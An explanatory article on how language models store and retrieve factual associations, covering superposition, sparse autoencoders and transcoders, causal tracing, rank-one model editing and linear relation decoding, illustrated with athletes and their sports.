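# Memorised facts as features in neural networks

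## What do "fact", "feature" and "memorised" mean inside a neural network?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To predict well, it has to store many facts. For example, any sport would grammatically complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", but only "basketball" is true. Training stores these facts in the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer those computations, have spent years trying to work out what form the stored facts take.

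Much of that work describes networks in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. If "plays basketball" is a feature, a researcher can find it, measure it and change it. It is far from clear that features can describe everything a network has memorised. That depends largely on whether we are describing the answer, the person, or the step from the person to the answer.

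### Facts and memorisation

A fact here is a stored association of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport of, basketball). A network has memorised a fact if its weights store that association and nothing else in them would have produced the answer. Athletes are a good example because their names reveal little about which sport they play. Learning that Michael Jordan played basketball is almost no help in predicting another athlete's sport, except as evidence of how common each sport is. A task is pure memorisation if this holds strictly, so that old examples help with new ones only through the base rates of the answers.

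Arithmetic is the usual contrast to memorised facts. But Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Memory³* that a model might complete "123 × 456 =" correctly either because it can multiply or because it has stored a table of products. Its answers to the problems in the table would be the same either way, so telling which it does requires looking inside the model.

Memorising a fact differs from verbatim recitation, in which a model repeats part of its training text word for word. A model that has stored Michael Jordan's sport can supply it in a sentence nobody has written before. Memorising a fact also differs from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new data because it has fitted chance patterns in its training data. Storing Jordan's sport improves the model's predictions on new text.

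### From tokens to a prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Michael Jordan" typically becomes two of them. It looks up a vector for each token, the embedding, and from then on maintains one vector per position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is a stack of layers that read from the residual stream and add to it. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several heads, and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates roughly like this:

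x_mid = x + Σ_h attn_h(x, earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The vector at any point is the sum of the token's embedding and every output so far. It has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The Pythia models, which interpretability researchers use often, run the attention and MLP in each layer in parallel instead of one after the other, so an MLP's input does not include the output of its own layer's attention heads.

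Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give the current position and each earlier one, reads information from them, and adds it to the current position. At the position of "Jordan", a head can fetch the information that the previous token was "Michael". The position of "Michael" cannot receive information about "Jordan", because heads cannot read from later positions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into the model's prediction, which is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

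Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding feeds directly into the unembedding. This model can predict the next token only from the current one. That is enough for "Barack" to raise the score of "Obama", but not to retrieve Michael Jordan's sport, because "Jordan" is also a country and the surname of many other people. A model needs layers to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" before it can retrieve anything about the man.

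### The MLP as a table of keys and values

The MLP transforms each position separately. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

MLP(x) = V·σ(Kx)

Here K is a matrix with one row per neuron, V a matrix with one column per neuron, and σ a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. There are typically four times as many neurons as there are dimensions in the residual stream. The same formula as a sum over neurons is

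MLP(x) = Σ_i σ(k_i · x) v_i

Neuron i measures how well the input matches its own vector k_i by taking their dot product, then adds the vector v_i to the output in proportion to the match.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call k_i a key and v_i a value, and treat the layer as a memory in which an input that matches a key retrieves its value. Any MLP can be described this way, even one with random weights, so they tested whether the keys of a trained model match anything a person would recognise. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to find patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly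 shallow, such as passages that end in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

The study gives only modest support for the idea that a single neuron stores a single fact, with "Michael Jordan" as its key and "basketball" as its value. The annotators found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, and they looked only at the strongest activations. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its individual values. Keys and values were also only weakly linked. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the next word of the passage that most strongly activated the key up to 3.5% of the time, which is small but far above chance (0.0004%). In the lower layers the figure was close to zero. Geva and colleagues suggest that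 lower layers may write in a format that does not translate directly into vocabulary. The key-value reading therefore describes what an MLP can do, but leaves open how many neurons a fact occupies.

Many newer models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, use a gated MLP with three matrices, in which each neuron reads its input with two vectors and multiplies the results. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that the key-value interpretation still applies here, with a small change. When a gated neuron is strongly active, it responds to roughly one direction if its output is positive and another if its output is negative, so it can count as two entries in the table.

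### Features as directions

If a fact need not sit in one neuron, what other unit could describe it? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, propose directions. Suppose features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present in an input to degrees a_1, a_2, a_3. The representation is linear if the activation vector is

x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + a_3 w_3 + …

with a fixed direction w_i for each feature. Only this last step has to be linear. The feature itself can depend on the text in as complicated a way as one likes, and "plays basketball" had better do so, given what athletes' names look like. One reason to expect directions is that they suit the machinery: a neuron in the next layer takes a dot product, and so can pick out a direction in a single step.

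"Feature" is harder to define, and Elhage and colleagues don't settle on a definition. Counting any function of the input would let in arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude those nobody has understood yet. They lean towards defining features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. This definition is also awkward to apply to facts. An enormous network might well devote a neuron to Michael Jordan, but that would tell us little about whether a particular smaller network encodes him separately.

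*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates three tests for whether a particular network has a given feature, using a Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was sensitive to the bridge, because it became active at pictures of it and at mentions of it in many phrasings and languages. It was specific, because it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. It also had a causal effect on the output, because the model described itself as the bridge when the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. The same three tests should apply to an "is Michael Jordan" feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

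### Superposition

A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, too few to give every athlete a separate one. In superposition, a network encodes more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

The smallest interesting case is three features in a plane. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours, but sports will do as well. Place the directions 120 degrees apart:

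basketball = (1, 0)

baseball = (−1/2, √3/2)

football = (−1/2, −√3/2)

For someone who plays only basketball, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product with each direction is 1 for basketball and −1/2 for each of the other two sports, and a ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros. The resulting readings are exactly right, even though three features share two dimensions. For someone who plays basketball and baseball, the activation is (1/2, √3/2), and the readings after the ReLU are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The nonzero readings are for the right sports but are too low. For someone who plays all three, the directions add up to (0, 0), the same activation as for someone who plays none. The scheme works as long as few features are present at once, a condition called sparsity.

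When five features are arranged as a pentagon in a plane, neighbouring directions have a dot product of about 0.31, so a feature that is present also produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each of its neighbours. Adding a constant of −0.31 before the ReLU removes the false readings and lowers the true one from 1 to 0.69. Small networks learn this arrangement in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the model represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five as a pentagon.

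Packing in more features than dimensions works much better in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The number of features that can be present at once grows more slowly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, with well-spread directions, a ReLU readout recovers every combination of up to about √d features in d dimensions, ignoring constant factors. If the combinations are random, almost all of those with up to about d/log n features are recoverable, where n is the total number of features. Facts about people seem ideal for this kind of packing, because a passage rarely names more than a few athletes and any one athlete is absent from nearly all text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that rare or unimportant features can be packed together with the least harm, while frequent and important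 ones tend to get directions with less interference. These results come from theory and toy models, and Elhage's team warn that it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

Superposition would also explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron is a direction along one coordinate axis of the MLP's hidden layer. These axes are special because σ acts on each coordinate separately, which somewhat favours features that line up with them, but when there are more features than neurons, not all of them can. The residual stream has no special axes, because rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the predictions unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, and researchers have to find the interesting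 directions another way.

### Tools for finding features

The simplest method is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations for many athletes, labels each one "basketball" or "not basketball", and fits a logistic regression, P(basketball) = s(w·x), where s maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on athletes it was not fitted to, the activations contain the information and a single direction w is enough to read it. This does not show whether the network uses that direction.

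To find out what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation replaces part of its activity with zero, an average or the value from another input, and measures how the output changes. Activation patching is more targeted. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it, researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations, then run it on a second prompt with one activation swapped for the saved one. Suppose the first prompt is about Michael Jordan and the second is about Babe Ruth. If swapping in the vector from the end of Jordan's name changes the answer from "baseball" to "basketball", that vector carried the information needed to answer "basketball".

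Probes need labels, so they find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a second, much simpler network that a researcher trains on activations x of the model under study. In the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives, with ReLU as the non-linearity, an encoder and a decoder compute

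f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i(x)|

The left-hand term makes the output x̂ resemble the input. The sum on the right penalises activity, so only a few entries of f(x) are nonzero on any given input. (A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries.) Each entry is a latent, and its column in W_dec is the direction it represents. The method assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) aim for a dictionary with a close match for every true feature of the network. They also say that the true features are unknown, which is why a latent is at best a candidate for a feature. They supported individual candidates with evidence such as ablation. For example, removing a latent that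 was active on apostrophes mainly lowered the score of a following "s".

A transcoder uses the same equations as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again with few active latents. It therefore describes a step of the network's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes a state of the network. This makes transcoders more promising for studying how a network gets from a name to a sport. Dunefsky and colleagues found the two about equally easy to interpret. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, they could make sense of 41 out of 50 transcoder latents and 38 out of 50 sparse autoencoder latents. Transcoders can be very wide. Those for the Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each.

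Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents were copies of single neurons in the MLP that the transcoder imitates, with matching reading and writing vectors. In late layers of Gemma models, these copies made up between 6% and 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, and between 58% and 83% of all latent activity. The other latents varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's behaviour less well. Early layers had few copies of neurons.

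That counts in favour of neurons, but their results on two-word phrases favour transcoder latents, and a name such as "Michael Jordan" is a two-word phrase. For each of 1,500 common phrases, they picked out the transcoder latent and the neuron that best detected it. The latent activated most strongly on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron almost never did. Yet the neurons scored an average of 0.988 out of 1 on the standard measure of how well they distinguished the phrases from other text. A high score on this measure therefore doesn't show that a neuron or latent represents the phrase.

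### Three claims

People who say that a network's factual knowledge consists of features may mean any of three things.

- The attribute claim: once the model has retrieved Jordan's sport, "plays basketball" is a feature.
- The entity claim: "is Michael Jordan" is a feature, separate from everything that is true of him.
- The lookup claim: the computation that leads from the tokens of the name to the sport breaks down into features, each of which means something and does part of the work.

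These three claims are easy to conflate. Beckmann and Queloz, for instance, describe a model's grasp of a fact as a link between the concept of Michael Jordan and that of a basketball player. This description assumes all three, but evidence for one need not support the others. A probe that reads athletes' sports from the residual stream supports the attribute claim but does not show how the sport got there.

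Two imaginary networks show how much the claims can differ. Both use one MLP layer to store which sport each of 1,000 athletes plays. Before that layer, attention adds a vector for the athlete's first name to a vector for the surname.

The tidy network has one neuron per athlete. All the name vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Jordan's neuron has the key "Michael" + "Jordan" and a constant of −1, and its value is the basketball direction. For Michael Jordan, the dot product is 2, so the neuron outputs 1. For anyone who shares only one of his names, the dot product is 1, so the neuron outputs 0. All three claims are true of this network, and the whole table can be read from its weights.

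The messy network has 2,000 neurons with random keys, so each neuron responds to an arbitrary collection of athletes. Each athlete produces a list of 2,000 numbers, and we need a matrix V that turns every list into the right sport direction. That gives 1,000 equations for the 2,000 unknowns in each row of V, so barring bad luck an exact solution exists. With that V, the output contains the correct sport for every athlete, and a probe would read it without error. The attribute claim is therefore fully true, but the lookup claim is false, because no neuron in the layer stands for a person, a sport or a helpful clue, and the entries of V are just whatever numbers solve the equations.

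The entity claim is hard to pin down here, because the algebra that produced V also gives a direction in the hidden layer whose value is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other 999 athletes. It would give such a direction for any set of athletes. If the existence of a direction were enough, every athlete and every arbitrary set of athletes would have a feature. This is why the causal test matters, and the Jordan direction fails it because nothing in the messy network uses that direction as a unit.

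Real networks do not have random keys, and training may well produce something tidier. The construction proves only that successfully reading off attributes does not guarantee that an intelligible lookup exists.

A transcoder trained on the messy layer could learn one latent per athlete, as in the tidy network, and a defender of the lookup claim could offer this as a reply. Each latent would be a microfeature, which is a property of a single example, rather than a macrofeature, which many examples share. The transcoder would give the right output for all 1,000 names, but it would not show how the 2,000 neurons together produce that output. It would amount to a list of the athletes and their sports, which the researcher already had.

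## How does a language model get from a name to a fact about it?

In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the name comes before the relation, and attention cannot reach later tokens. When the model processes "Jordan", it therefore has no information about whether the prompt concerns his sport, his country or his height. It has to produce the answer four tokens later, at "of". Between 2022 and 2024, researchers worked out a standard account of how models do this, mostly by studying three that are now old and small: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-2.8b.

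According to this account, early attention heads copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and the MLP layers there add attributes such as basketball, Chicago and American. Attention also brings information about the relation, "plays the sport of", to the final position. Later attention heads there then retrieve the sport from the "Jordan" position. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a version of this as the "canonical picture". If this account is right, the lookup happens mainly at the last token of the name, before the model processes the relation.

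### Causal tracing

The first strong evidence for this came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that runs the model three times, to find which internal states of GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) matter most when it completes a fact.

In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all of its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third run they add the noise again, but put back one saved activation, at one position and one layer, and let the model compute the rest as usual. The indirect effect of that activation is

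IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. The new finding was the effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token. MLP outputs there had an effect of up to 6.6 points, and attention outputs only 1.6.

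Meng and colleagues then restored a state while holding the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers mostly still did. This suggests that a low-layer state helps only because the middle MLPs process it. The researchers proposed that each of these MLPs takes a vector encoding the subject and outputs memorised properties of the subject.

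### Rank-one editing

If the middle MLPs store facts, changing one of these MLPs should make it possible to change a fact. Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to do this. ROME treats the MLP's output matrix V as an associative memory that returns a value vector v when multiplied by a key vector k. The key is the activity of all the layer's neurons at the end of the name, so a fact does not need its own neuron.

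To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes the key k* by averaging the neurons' activity over texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

V_new = V + (v* − Vk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C records which directions keys tend to use in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by k* gives V_new k* = v*, as intended, and the factor C⁻¹ keeps the disturbance to other keys small.

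On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so that score alone is not very informative. The stronger claim was that ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases without changing the model's answers about other subjects, whereas earlier methods achieved only one of the two.

A clean edit shows that the subject has a sufficiently distinctive key. This is a much weaker claim than the lookup claim, and it doesn't establish that the layer had already stored the Space Needle's location. In the messy network from the previous section, which has 2,000 neurons with random keys, a single rank-one edit to V would change Michael Jordan's sport to baseball and leave the other 999 athletes as they were, barring bad luck with the keys. A clean edit is therefore compatible with a lookup in which no neuron means anything.

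### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, exposed a further problem with inferring that a fact is stored where it can be edited. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a range of layers, edited the fact at those same layers, and checked whether a larger tracing effect predicted a better edit.

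The size of a fact's tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well editing that layer would work. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that people usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20, but editing the usual layers still worked on them.

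Some of this looks like a ceiling effect, because edits achieved over 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. However, the result also held for other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

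If an edit works at nearly every layer, its success at one of them doesn't show where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit overrides what other layers contribute. For instance, one edited layer might write "baseball" strongly enough to outweigh the "basketball" that five others have written. The edit shows that the layer can determine the answer, but not that it did so before the edit.

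Causal tracing can still show which states carry information about the fact as the model runs, but it is weaker evidence about which weights store it. A state can carry the answer because its own layer supplied it or because an earlier layer did. Researchers also usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, which makes the location less precise.

### What the last token of the name contains

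Tracing shows that the state at the end of the name matters, but it doesn't show what that state contains. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined its contents, using about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

Attention knockout tests how information moves between positions by preventing the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J). Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the final position before the critical information about the subject does.

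To see what the subject's vector contains by then, the researchers applied the model's unembedding to it, as if it were the final layer's output, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, not counting common words. At the last token of the name, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Averaging the embeddings of the name's tokens gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related tokens came from later in the network. When the researchers zeroed ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position in GPT-2, the attributes rate fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention instead reduced it by less than 30%.

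The attributes rate is a loose measure of factual knowledge. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", but also "career" and "Award", which fit thousands of other people. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The vector seems to hold many associations, with the true attributes prominent among them. Reading it through the unembedding is only an approximation, especially in early layers.

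In the last stage, attention heads have to select the answer from the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top token of an attention layer's output at the final position was the model's eventual answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%. When attention did extract the answer, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so the heads were not just copying the top-ranked token.

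Some of the attention heads seem to store facts themselves, which complicates the idea that MLPs hold the facts and attention only moves them. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some head mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer, with the answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads.

### Separate mechanisms that add up

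In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found a cruder process in Pythia-2.8b than the word "extract" suggests, which is a head receiving a question and fetching the answer. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could estimate how much each head adds directly to the logit of each answer, and split that amount by the tokens the head was reading from. They called a head a subject head if at least ten times as much of its contribution to the correct answer's logit came from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, and a relation head if the ratio was reversed.

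Subject heads extract attributes of the subject. Relation heads, given "plays the sport of", raise the scores of many sports, almost regardless of who the athlete is. Mixed heads do some of both. The MLP layers at the final position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

None of these has to solve the task alone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the subject heads add 3 to the logits of "basketball", "NBA" and "Chicago", while everything driven by the relation adds 3 to "basketball", "tennis" and "golf". Either group alone would leave a three-way tie, but together they give "basketball" 6 and the other four words 3 each. The model exponentiates logits to turn them into probabilities, so "basketball" is e³, or about 20, times as likely as each rival and gets 83% of the probability shared among the five.

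This also explains why a head may supply an attribute that is irrelevant to the prompt. A head's attention pattern determines where it reads, and a fixed matrix determines what it copies. One subject head that copies sports attends to the name in almost any prompt that calls for a fact, so it still raises the score of "basketball" when given "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. It does little harm here because no component driven by the relation also raises the score of "basketball".

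The sports head is better evidence for the attribute claim than a probe would be, because it acts as a linear readout of a person's sport that the model itself uses. It produces no sport when applied to Stephen Hawking. Other researchers had already read attributes from the same position, but with linear maps they fitted themselves.

The details are tentative because the dataset was small and hand-written, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. In mixed heads, the relation's tokens also contributed to the correct answer, apparently because information about the subject had already spread to them. The final position can therefore get information about Jordan from those tokens as well as from the end of the name.

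The account also fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Training a pathway that enriches A and then extracts B does not train a pathway from B to A.

We know roughly where the MLPs look up that "Michael" plus "Jordan" means a basketball player, but not how they do it. Researchers later tried to work this out for athletes and their sports.

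### Newer models

Later work has supported the outline of this account better than its details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing and knockout experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs at the end of the subject mattered most. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store many of their facts in attention.

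The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced the tracing effect by only 8%, while severing the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84%. Zeroing attention over five consecutive early layers did more damage. But early attention also combines the tokens of a name, and a model that cannot combine "Michael" with "Jordan" will fail to find the man's sport wherever it is stored. This wouldn't explain why Qwen differs from GPT, and Choe and colleagues leave the cause open. One of the LLaMA models behaved like Qwen, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

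Redundancy makes it harder to interpret experiments that disable parts of a model. Earlier studies found backup attention heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports similar redundancy in the layers that process the name. If several layers can supply the same attribute, removing one may change very little, even if it normally contributes.

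Recall does not need MLPs in principle either. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical construction of a one-layer, attention-only model that recalls every fact in a simple artificial language. One head handles the relation and another filters out attributes that do not belong to the subject, much as in the additive account. But each subject is a single token, so the model never has to combine a first name with a surname.

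Almost all of these experiments use prompts that ask for one fact the model already knows. Models often fail to recall the same facts when a question needs two of them, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on such questions. Boosting the neurons most associated with the two facts corrected between 31% and 38% of the wrong answers. Boosting random neurons corrected between 1% and 18%, depending on the model.

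### How the pathway forms in training

Language models seem to develop the attention circuits for recalling facts before they learn most of the facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a plateau early in training during which these circuits form but recall of facts about individuals does not improve. Attention that gathers a name's tokens at its last token appears within a few hundred training steps. The proposed reason for the plateau is that, until attention links the answer back to the name, the training signal from a wrong answer mostly reaches irrelevant tokens.

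After that, the model learns common facts quickly. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studied OLMo, a model with public training checkpoints, and found that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it, even early in training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B. The model first reached 80% accuracy on a group of mostly geographical relations after about 104 billion tokens of training. It needed about 293 billion to do so for relations whose answer is a person's name, such as a film's director.

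The heads involved in recall kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. Their number grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Of the heads that contributed only to particular answers in either the final model or the last snapshot before it, only about 20% had this role in both. The MLP layers looked far more stable, and most of them contributed to nearly every token. But Hakimi and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a single unit and used a stricter threshold for layers than for heads. A layer with thousands of neurons could look general on this measure even if many of its neurons responded to only a few names.

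## Can an entity's attributes be read off as directions?

On the standard account, the vector at the end of "Michael Jordan" contains basketball, Chicago, American and much else by the middle layers. The attribute claim is that each of these is a feature. Chughtai and colleagues' sports head is evidence for the claim because it reads a person's sport linearly, but their dataset was small. Other researchers have since tested the claim on dozens of relations and thousands of entities, and the results depend a good deal on how strict the test is.

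### What a probe shows

Training a linear probe is the easiest test to run, but it is also easy to pass for the wrong reasons. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on vectors from layer 7 of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. The vectors came from the last token of the names of cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. On the same entities in new prompts, the classifiers were at least 99% accurate for all 23 attributes. On new entities, accuracy was 96% for a city's continent, 78% for its country, 60% for its language and 18% for its latitude. For laureates, it was 82% for the field of the prize and 1% for the year of birth.

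The near-perfect scores mean very little. The vectors have 4,096 entries, and there were only 800 cities. Unless the cities' vectors happen to be linearly dependent, some linear readout will reproduce any labels at all for 800 cities, including the results of coin flips. A probe can therefore memorise the table itself, for the same reason that the messy network in the first section had a direction for every arbitrary set of athletes. Testing on held-out entities rules this out. So does a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which a second probe learns random labels. If it does as well as the real one, the real score says nothing about the network. (On held-out entities a probe for random labels can only guess, so this control matters mainly when the test reuses entities.)

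Low scores also need careful interpretation. A classifier for past tense scored 0% on new verbs because every verb in the dataset has its own past tense, so the classifier had never seen the right answers. Treating each latitude or year as a separate category also ignores the fact that 41 is close to 42. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) cites earlier studies that found latitude, longitude and birth year along single directions.

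A probe can also predict an attribute from the name alone, before the model has retrieved any fact about the entity. "Giovanni", for example, suggests a man and probably an Italian. A baseline probe trained on the embeddings of the name's tokens can control for this. It should be given all the tokens, because the embedding of "Jordan" is the same whether or not "Michael" precedes it. Only the improvement over this baseline is evidence of retrieval.

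Even a probe that passes all these controls needs a causal test, in which a researcher changes the activation along the probed direction and checks whether the answer changes. But the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction that the feature adds to the activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore separates the assumption that features can be read linearly (linear accessibility) from the assumption that they are represented linearly (linear representation).

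Suppose "plays basketball" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "is American" adds (0.6, 0.8). A probe can read basketball without interference by taking the dot product with (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for "plays basketball" and 0 for "is American". The corresponding probe vector for American is (0, 1.25). If we add (1, −0.75) to turn an athlete into a basketball player, we also lower the American reading by about 0.94, whereas adding (1, 0) leaves it unchanged. So if adding a probe's vector also changes other attributes, that does not by itself refute the claim that attributes are represented as directions.

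### One linear map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found a way to avoid training a probe at all. Let s be the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and o the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. For a given relation, everything the model computes in between is a complicated function, o = F(s). Near one particular subject s₀, calculus gives

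F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each entry of o with respect to each entry of s. Multiplying out gives

o ≈ Ws + b, with W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀

Any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so the interesting claim is that the same W and b work for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight subjects and tested the result on others. The averaged W underestimated how much o changes between subjects, by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3 in the four relations they report, so they multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J).

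They scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map's top token matches the model's own top token. Causality measures whether running the map backwards can change the answer. To move a subject from answer o to answer o′, they computed

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

added Δs to the subject's vector, and checked whether the model now gave the new answer. In practice they used a low-rank version of the inverse, because the full inverse mostly amplifies noise.

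These are some of the results for GPT-J, counting only facts that the model gets right:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Person's university | 69 | 64% | 91% |
| Person's occupation | 31 | 49% | 66% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
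| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Faithfulness exceeded 60% for just under half of the 47 relations. Linear methods failed even on facts that GPT-J knew. It could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no linear method tested matched more than 6% of its answers. The researchers suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

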